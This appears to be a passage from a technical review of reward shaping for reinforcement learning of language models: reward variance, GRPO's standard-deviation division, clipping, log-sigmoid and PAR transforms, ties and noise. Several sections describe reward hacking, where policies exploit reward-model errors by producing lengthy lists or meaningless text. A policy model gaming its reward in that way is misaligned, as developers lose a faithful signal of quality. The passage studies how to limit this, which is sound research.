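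| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

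On-policy pairs doubled the reward variance and added 7 points of accuracy on Pythia's own responses, the ones that matter during training. This is probably because Pythia's responses resemble each other more than they resemble UltraFeedback's, so a reward model has to be trained on pairs of them to learn how they differ. Accuracy on other responses fell mostly when the share of on-policy pairs rose from 75% to 100%. At 75%, the reward model lost 3 points of that accuracy and kept nearly all the benefit.

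The effect on variance does not appear in every setup. When the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, all five mixes gave a variance between 0.69 and 0.76. On-policy accuracy still rose, from 56.7% to 70.2%.

The team then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO under each reward model, three times each. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.834 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy on Pythia's responses correlated at −0.283 with the ground-truth gain. The negative sign is due in large part to the perfectly accurate model, whose scores the team had deliberately shrunk. All these correlations are based on only six reward models. RLOO also leaves the shrunken scores small, whereas GRPO would largely undo the shrinking by dividing by each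 group's standard deviation.

Muting less easily explains the result for ArmoRM itself. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. The advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which the team attributes to reward hacking.

The four repetitions with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia give a more sober picture:

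| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance plus accuracy, and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Same, different score normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Same, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Same, policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The correlation of 0.83 is the highest of the five. Variance predicts well how fast the proxy reward rises, but on its own it predicts the ground truth reward much less well. Averaging variance with accuracy helps in every row, though only slightly in the last, where the reward models barely differed in variance.

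A short calculation shows why one would expect this. The optimal policy, proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), stays at π₀ when the KL penalty is infinitely strong. Relax the penalty by raising 1/β from zero, and the two expected rewards begin to rise at these rates:

proxy: Var(r)

ground truth: Cov(r, g) = ρ · sd(r) · sd(g)

Here sd is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between proxy and ground truth over the policy's own responses. A wide spread of proxy scores raises the ground truth reward only in proportion to ρ. The pattern in the table fits this path, although gradient training of a neural network doesn't follow it exactly.

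### Public reward models

In a further test, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with very different scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of ranking accuracy, to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Proxy gain | Ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
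| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for all six policies. It never produced the best policy, and it produced the worst for four of the six. Its accuracy on the policies' responses was also the lowest, so much of the spread in its scores had little to do with what ArmoRM rewards.

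The best reward model varied between policies, as the theory predicts. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for four of them, but RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scores 16 points lower on RewardBench, was best for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B did better than RM-Tulu-V2-8B by less than the variation between runs.

Variance and accuracy together don't capture everything that makes a reward model effective, as the two GRM models show. On Pythia-1B they were equally accurate, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance, yet it produced smaller gains in both rewards. With GRPO the gap in ground-truth gains was wider, at 0.067 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B against 0.131 for the other model. These results don't violate the theorem, which only sets a minimum time.

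### When the variance is noise

Reward variance counts every difference between scores, whether or not it reflects quality. Suppose the proxy equals the ground truth plus an error e that is unrelated to it, for instance because the reward model separates equally good responses. Then

Var(r) = Var(g) + Var(e), but Cov(r, g) = Var(g)

The error makes the proxy reward rise faster but does not increase the ground truth reward. A developer who chose reward models by variance alone would favour those with the largest errors.

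The harm from scoring error depends on whether the error is random each time. A language model acting as judge, for example, may give the same response a slightly different score on every call. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that if such noise averages zero, the policy gradient estimate remains correct on average and only its variance grows. *Learning to Present* (2026), on training a model to make slides, warns that learning becomes unreliable when the variance of the true rewards is smaller than the variance of the noise. This is a rule of thumb, because more samples can still average the noise away. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the averaging happens within one response. If a response answers N problems and its reward is the share it gets right, the variance due to chance shrinks as 1/N, while the variance due to real differences in quality remains.

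A trained reward model, by contrast, normally gives the same text the same score, so scoring a response again doesn't remove the error. If the error follows a pattern, such as higher scores for longer answers, the policy will learn that pattern.

With pass/fail rewards, noise can raise the variance while weakening the gradient signal. If 10% of a policy's answers are right and the checker is perfect, the reward variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the checker instead passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, it passes 30% of all answers, so the variance rises to 0.21. But the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.5, which halves the expected gradient. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to analyse this case and finds that a checker with a difference of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to reach the same result. As long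 as the difference stays positive, noise slows training but doesn't change the final result.

Variance that stays high can also be a bad sign. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), the standard deviation of rewards on grade-school mathematics fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 as the models learned. It stayed high on harder problems for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper interprets this as a sign that they were guessing.

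Reward variance is more informative once noise is removed. *p1* (2026) removes it in a related task, the search for a good system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). It subtracts the variance that comes from randomly sampling responses and keeps the variance between system prompts. Across ten mathematics problems, the gain in training reward rose roughly linearly with the remaining variance.

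### Attempts to raise the variance

Multiplying all scores by a constant raises reward variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, this scaling didn't change the trends. Amplifying small score differences can do harm in image generation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two common reward models give almost equal scores to images made from the same prompt. Dividing by that tiny spread makes training optimize for trivial differences, so the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

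In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replaced each group's scores with those that have the largest variance while keeping the original order and average and staying within fixed upper and lower limits. The new scores always take at most three distinct values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between. They tested the method on Pythia with the two GRM reward models and with ArmoRM as ground truth, running each configuration four times. It reached a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary GRPO in the same number of steps.

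Yang and colleagues present this as support for the variance theory, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of variance. The larger variance itself probably didn't make training faster, because GRPO's normalisation gives the advantages the same overall spread with or without the adjustment. For example, suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 0.6, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.4, with limits of 0 and 1. The adjustment turns the scores into 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises their variance about fiftyfold. After GRPO's division, the advantages go from 1.41, 0.14, −0.14 and −1.41 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The two middle responses, which had nearly equal scores, now receive strong pushes in opposite directions.

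Another way to increase reward variance is to choose prompts on which the scores differ, without changing the scores themselves. With pass/fail rewards, the variance is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the spread √(p(1 − p)) for each question, where p is the policy's success rate, and uses the predictions to select questions. Because p changes as the policy improves, the predictor has to keep training too, and it takes four training steps for each policy step. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the idea to tasks without checkable answers by adapting the prompts to the policy. A judge scores the responses to these tasks, so a prompt can have high variance merely because the judge is inconsistent on it.

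## Scale and shape: normalising, clipping and bending scores

Developers often transform a reward model's scores before using them in an update, by multiplying them, dividing them by their spread, clipping them at a limit or bending them along a curve. These transformations can create ties but otherwise preserve the ranking of responses. They change how strongly each difference between scores affects the policy.

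### Shifts and multiples

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because the baseline subtracts it again. Multiplying every score by c does have an effect, which one can read off the optimal policy:

π₀(y | x) · exp(c · r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/c))

The right-hand side is the optimum for the original scores with a KL weight of β/c. The same equivalence holds during training, because E[c · r] − β · KL equals c times (E[r] − (β/c) · KL). The factor c acts like a higher learning rate, but the Adam optimiser largely cancels it by dividing each step by the gradient's usual size. With Adam, multiplying the scores therefore has mostly the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

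### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO scales the scores differently for each prompt, dividing them by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two responses with different scores, each score lies half the gap between them away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The advantages are therefore always +1 and −1, so they depend only on the sign of the score difference (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

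Larger groups behave similarly if the policy has only two possible responses. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gradient is p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the chance of the better response and Δ is the score gap. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) · Δ, so dividing by it gives a gradient of √(p(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the gap.

| Chance of the better response | No division, gap 1 | No division, gap 0.01 | With division, any gap |
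|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Dividing scores by their standard deviation for each prompt makes a gap of 0.01 move the policy as much as a gap of 1, even though the smaller gap may be meaningless. It also gives more relative weight to prompts where one response is much more likely than the other. A prompt with a 1% chance of the better response has 4% of the gradient of an evenly split prompt before the division and 20% after it.

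*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), only subtracts the group mean, so it is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. It also removes GRPO's division by response length, which penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics with both algorithms. Dr. GRPO kept the model's reasoning performance and made its wrong answers much shorter. But they removed both divisions at once, and removing the length division would be expected to shorten wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

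Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the goal. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that, with pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin √p, while Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p itself. On the arcsine scale, raising p from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. For a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises extreme prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

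Small groups weaken this effect. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no correct answer and give no gradient. Averaged over all its groups of eight, the gradient is 54% of what the large-group formula predicts.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that the division makes training more stable by evening out the size of the advantages across prompts. This is reasonable when an exact checker supplies the rewards, because any difference within a group is then real. But a reward model's scores differ even when the responses are equally good. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the error that the division lets into the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

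The most direct test for reward models comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2% and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct answers to the same question also rose slightly. On mathematics with pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference.

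*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) had reduced the sampling variance of its rewards to about 0.00001. When all responses in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO's division raised this variance back to 1 and made the advantages random. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but in the framework that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used, it is 0.000001, far too small to prevent this amplification. That paper trained agents with a small bonus for good predictions added to the main reward. In groups where every attempt failed, only the bonus varied, so the division cancelled its coefficient. Over a tenfold range of coefficients, the advantages were about equally large and training collapsed every time.

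An outlier has the opposite effect. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model wrongly gives a fourth a score of 100. The standard deviation is about 43, so the outlier gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60. The update treats those three almost alike, even though they differ in quality. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that the differences between the other responses' advantages shrink towards zero as the outlier grows.

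The division can also change which policy is best. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using scoring rules that give the highest average reward for an honest probability. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and scored worse under both rules tested, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it.

However, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make training worse, particularly when the reward is a sum of several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with ordinary GRPO, and none did without the division. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised the share to 81%.

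### Clipping

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and sometimes every score below a floor with the floor. With a ceiling of 5, scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9 become 4, 5, 5 and 5, and their advantages over the group mean change from −2, −1, 0 and +3 to −0.75, +0.25, +0.25 and +0.25. The response that scored 9 now has the same advantage as those that scored 5 and 6, which is useful if the 9 was an error. If all four responses score above 5, their advantages are all zero and the group gives no gradient.

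This differs from the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which limits how far a token's probability can move before the token stops contributing to the update. That clipping limits the size of a step but doesn't remove the incentive for extreme scores.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

A smooth curve can reduce large scores gradually. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived one from probabilities in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose each response is either good or not, and the target policy is the starting policy conditioned on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, the target policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y). The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective with reward u and β = 1 is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)). The two policies are the same if u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y). Changing β only strengthens or weakens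 the preference for good responses.

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is the logistic function of the score difference, which gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reference score r_ref is essential because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. This has not mattered until now, but a bent curve treats a shift from 0 to 1 differently from a shift from 5 to 6, so the choice of zero would determine which responses count as good enough. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt cancels the arbitrary offset.

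Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better one by 10 if it uses raw scores and by 1.01 if it uses transformed scores. Hardly any reader would notice the difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

The logarithm also provides a way to combine several rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the chance that it is good in both respects is the product of the two chances. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so one can transform each reward and add the results. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, because the second response's very high score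 on one property makes up for its low score on the other. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed scores favour the balanced response by 1.8 to 1.

The team used Anthropic's preference data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set and took prompts for PPO from the other half. The policy was a small PaLM 2 model. The reference score for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses from the starting policy, and the one for harmlessness was the score of a stock refusal. The team trained policies with many different KL weights and compared them at equal distance from the starting policy, so a change of scale alone could not produce a difference.

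At every distance, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the starting policy, whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences or a prompted PaLM 2. Policies trained on raw scores had also learned to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a therapist or lawyer, and the transformation made both much rarer. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it only shifts the scores. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using raw scores.

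When optimising for two properties at once, adding the transformed rewards worked better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. The advantage also appeared in best-of-N sampling and close to the starting policy, where there is little reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute it there to combining the rewards better.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their Preference As Reward (PAR) compares each response with M responses from the starting policy and averages the results:

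r_PAR = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r_ref,m)

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to the old ones. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. They reason that large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train and that hacking happens at high scores.

The slope of a transformation determines how much of a small score difference reaches the update. The table compares four options, with clipping limits 3 points above and below the reference.

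| Score minus reference | Raw score | Clipping at ±3 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Well above the reference, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid flatten out in almost the same way. Well below it, the sigmoid flattens out again, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly its full slope. PAR uses the sigmoid, so it does little to separate a terrible response from a bad one. This matters less because PAR's references come from the starting policy, and most early responses score close to them.

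Fu and colleagues tested PAR by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. A language model compared the results with the starting policy. These are the results after one epoch, with the AlpacaEval win rate adjusted for length:

| Transformation | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
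| Raw scores | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping at one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores failed completely. When asked for a slide outline on chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way wrote a string of meaningless technical phrases. In a second epoch, PAR kept its win rate, while the minimum-maximum method's fell.

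Part of PAR's benefit probably comes from a stronger effective KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that the shape of the curve helped. PAR shrinks score differences to a quarter or less, and the KL weight β in these runs was only 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. The minimum-maximum method, which subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, came within 4 points of PAR. At any moment, it only shifts and rescales the scores, which is equivalent to using a larger β. Wang and colleagues separate scale from shape better by testing many KL weights for each transformation.

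Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero when trained on raw scores but remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either. PAR helped less with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 62% using PAR and 52% using raw scores, while Qwen3-4B-Base ended with 81% using PAR and 84% using raw scores. Fu and colleagues see this as a sign that PAR works largely by stabilising the value function, which GRPO doesn't have.

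GRPO's division by the standard deviation offers another explanation. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses these scores into a range of 0.017, which should leave almost no gradient, but GRPO's division then produces advantages between −1.64 and 0.91. The flat part of the curve therefore protects against reward hacking only if no later step restores the size of the differences.

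### What bounded rewards prevent, and what they cost

Limiting the reward reduces the policy's incentive to produce strange texts with very high scores. If a strange text scores 20 points above the reference and a good answer scores 4 above it, raw scores give the strange text a 16-point advantage. PAR converts the scores to 1.00 and 0.98, which reduces the advantage to about 0.02.

Bounding the reward limits how far the policy can move, but only loosely when β is small. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the optimal policy can make no response more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was at the start, and the KL divergence can't exceed B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this order in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. With B = 1 and PAR's β of 0.005, B/β is 200, so the bound allows almost any policy. Fu and colleagues' theorem on PAR's stability is similarly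 loose. It limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards, and this limit is one million at their setting of γ = 0.999.

Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference over the reference matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that. The sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope at 0.8, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores after they stop being reliable. It therefore delays hacking more than it prevents it, and they concede that it does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

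The drawback of a sigmoid reward is a weak gradient among very good responses. *SHIFT* (2026), on training video generators, tried the sigmoid of a discriminator's output as the reward. The outputs were so large that nearly all rewards were close to 0 or 1, the advantages shrank to almost nothing and training stalled. The team went back to raw outputs and clipped the advantages instead. But the sigmoid wasn't centred on a reference score, and uncentred curves also did badly in the language-model experiments, so the problem may have been where the curve was placed.

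Losing the distinctions among good responses may even be right for the final policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues asked which reward between 0 and B leads to the policy that users like best, assuming the reward model measures their preferences correctly. They found that the best reward is a step function, which gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average quality that the trained policy will reach. This threshold is higher than PAR's reference, which stays at the level of the starting policy, and is more like the 85th percentile used for the log-sigmoid. A higher reference delays saturation and preserves more gradient for improvement, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

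## Discrete scores: ties, rounding and lost gradient

The best reward in Wang, Lin and colleagues' analysis takes only two values, and many rewards used in practice take only a few. These rewards are discrete for different reasons, which affect the gradient differently. Some are sampled labels, where one person compares a response with a reference answer and the response gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Others are continuous scores that a developer has rounded or cut off at a threshold. A verifier, such as a unit test or an answer key, also returns 0 or 1, but there is no finer score to round because passing is the goal.

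Suppose people would prefer responses A, B and C to the reference 90%, 60% and 45% of the time.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| One sampled label, on average | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Variance of that label | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 if preferred more than half the time, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sampled labels leave the expected gradient unchanged. If b is the label and p(x, y) is the preference probability, the average of b for a given response is p, so

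E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[p(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The drawback is extra variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for response B. Averaging 24 labels reduces it to 0.01.

A threshold changes the expected gradient without adding randomness. The gap of 0.30 between A and B disappears and the gap of 0.15 between B and C grows to 1, however many samples the algorithm draws. Rounding has the same effect on a finer scale. Ji and colleagues give the example of two proof steps worth 3.6 and 4.4, which both round to 4. Steps worth 3.4 and 3.6, however, end up a full point apart.

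### Tied groups

If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage over the group mean is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the policy passes a test with probability p and writes n independent responses. They all pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(tie) = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Ties in groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
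|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Graded scores can tie too. If a judge with a five-point scale gives a 4 to 80% of a policy's responses, about 17% of groups of eight consist entirely of 4s.

These are calculated rates for a single prompt. The rate for a whole dataset depends on how success rates vary between prompts. If success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 2/(n + 1) of groups would tie, or 22% for groups of eight. Datasets with many very easy or very hard prompts have more ties, and the rate rises again late in training as the policy masters the easier prompts. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) and *LEEPS* (2026) both define the share of prompts whose rewards vary as a quantity to monitor, and *LEEPS* selects prompts before the policy answers them to keep this share high.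 In *ReDit* (2025), Wei, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and found that the gradient repeatedly fell to almost zero after step 2,000. They attribute this to batches in which most rewards were identical.

Ties don't bias the update if the algorithm only subtracts the group mean. The zeros from tied groups and the larger updates from mixed groups average out to (n − 1)/n of the true gradient, whatever the success rate. Ties still waste the computation used to generate the responses. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and then ties do distort the average, as the earlier figures for small groups showed.

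Bay and Yearick show that, under GRPO with pass/fail rewards, the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average of ∇ log π over the correct responses and its average over the wrong ones. With k correct responses out of n, the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. For a group of eight, that is 0.5 with four correct responses, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. The reward only divides the group into correct and wrong responses. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that every failure in a mixed group gets the same negative advantage, even if one of them is almost right.

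The group baseline contributes as much as the reward to the missing signal in tied groups. If PPO's value function predicts a reward of 0.3 and all eight responses fail, each gets an advantage of −0.3. This makes success more likely on average, but only slightly if success is rare, because most of the update moves probability from these failures to other failures.

One remedy is to discard tied groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. Another is to add artificial samples with a reward of 0 to a group of correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses this method. Adding one such sample to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. More zeros always increase the advantage, but the paper reports that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. This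 is unsurprising, since the zeros contain no information about which of the eight answers is best.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity, which can vary even when accuracy doesn't. When every response in a group gets the same accuracy reward, the advantages depend only on diversity. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight on the diversity reward, as it did with the prediction bonus described earlier.

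### Expected ratings from a judge

A language model acting as a judge normally writes its rating as a token. Suppose it gives 40% probability to "3" and 60% to "4". Sampling the token works like sampling a preference label. The rating averages 3.6, and its variance is again 0.24. Always taking the most likely token works like a threshold and returns 4 every time.

Expected Value Alignment (EVA), the method behind Ji and colleagues' proof judge, avoids both problems by averaging over the possible ratings:

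score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + 3 · P(3) + 4 · P(4) + 5 · P(5)

The probabilities come from a softmax over the logits of the five rating tokens alone. In the example, the score is 3.6. Having the judge write "3.6" would be less reliable, because the number spans several tokens and we can infer little about the full number from the probability of its first digit.

Experts rated about 1,800 proof proposals on a continuous scale from 1 to 5. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a critique and rounded ratings. They also added a loss for the squared difference between the model's expected rating and the experts' fractional one. They then tested the model on 400 other records. In the ranking test, it had to pick the better of a correct and a flawed proposal.

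| Judge | Squared error (logic) | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, rating read from the text | 0.485 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Separate output layer for the score | 0.312 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| EVA | 0.334 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

These results concern a learned reward model, but they don't isolate the benefit of averaging, because EVA also had more precise training data than the judge in the first row, which learned only from rounded ratings. Computing expected ratings from that judge's own probabilities would have separated the two effects. EVA's lead of 3.4 points over a separate output layer could be chance in a test of this size. Ji and colleagues did not train a policy with EVA, so its effect on reinforcement learning remains unknown.

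The score depends on the critique that precedes it. The rating probabilities sometimes shifted when the team sampled critiques at a temperature of 0.7, so they always use the most likely critique. This makes the score repeatable but not more accurate. Averaging over the rating probabilities also hides their spread, because a score of 3 can mean that all the probability is on 3 or that it is split evenly between 1 and 5.

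### Breaking ties with noise

Wei and colleagues' cruder remedy is to add independent, zero-mean noise to each rule-based reward. The noise typically lies between −0.05 and 0.05, or follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. With Gaussian noise, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 89.1% without noise. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached 52.6% instead of 48.0%. The noisy runs also did better after 1,000 steps than ordinary GRPO after 9,000.

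Razin and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the gain, although Wei and colleagues argue that it does because noise increases reward variance and so allows faster training. The theorem assumes exact gradients, which depend only on each response's average reward. Noise that averages zero doesn't change those averages, so it doesn't change the relevant variance either. Wei and colleagues also prove that such noise leaves the expected gradient before normalisation unchanged.

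GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more plausible source of the gain. In a tied group, the rewards differ only by the noise, which the division amplifies, so eight equally wrong answers receive strong random pushes that average zero. In mixed groups, the noise has almost no effect. The paper says that noise also prevents sudden large updates when an answer first succeeds, but a single correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65 without noise and about 2.64 with it.

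One of the paper's experiments fits this account. When the team replaced the rules with a learned reward model that gave continuous scores between 0 and 1, the noise made no discernible difference to speed or final performance. Continuous scores rarely tie, so the division has little to amplify. But amplification can't be the whole explanation, because the noise also raised the GSM8K accuracy of Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, by 1.6 points.

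Random updates might help by keeping the policy from settling too early. Some of the gain may also be chance. The accuracy tables give one figure per method, and a difference of 1.7 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is only about one and a half standard errors. The gain on MATH is less likely to be chance. Because earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, Wei and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with Llama and Mistral models, which improved too.

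### Failures above the group mean

Graded rewards allow a failed response to score above the group mean, which is impossible with pass/fail rewards. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that GRPO then reinforces the failure. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem is correct. The model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a rule compares the ratings with the known answer. A correct verdict earns 1 or 0.5, depending on how far apart the ratings are, and a wrong one earns −1 or −2.

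In one example, the model gives a wrong verdict and earns −1. The group mean is −1.125, so the verdict gets an advantage of +0.125 and becomes more likely. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give this mean. All eight verdicts would then be wrong, and GRPO would reinforce seven of them. In one batch early in training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

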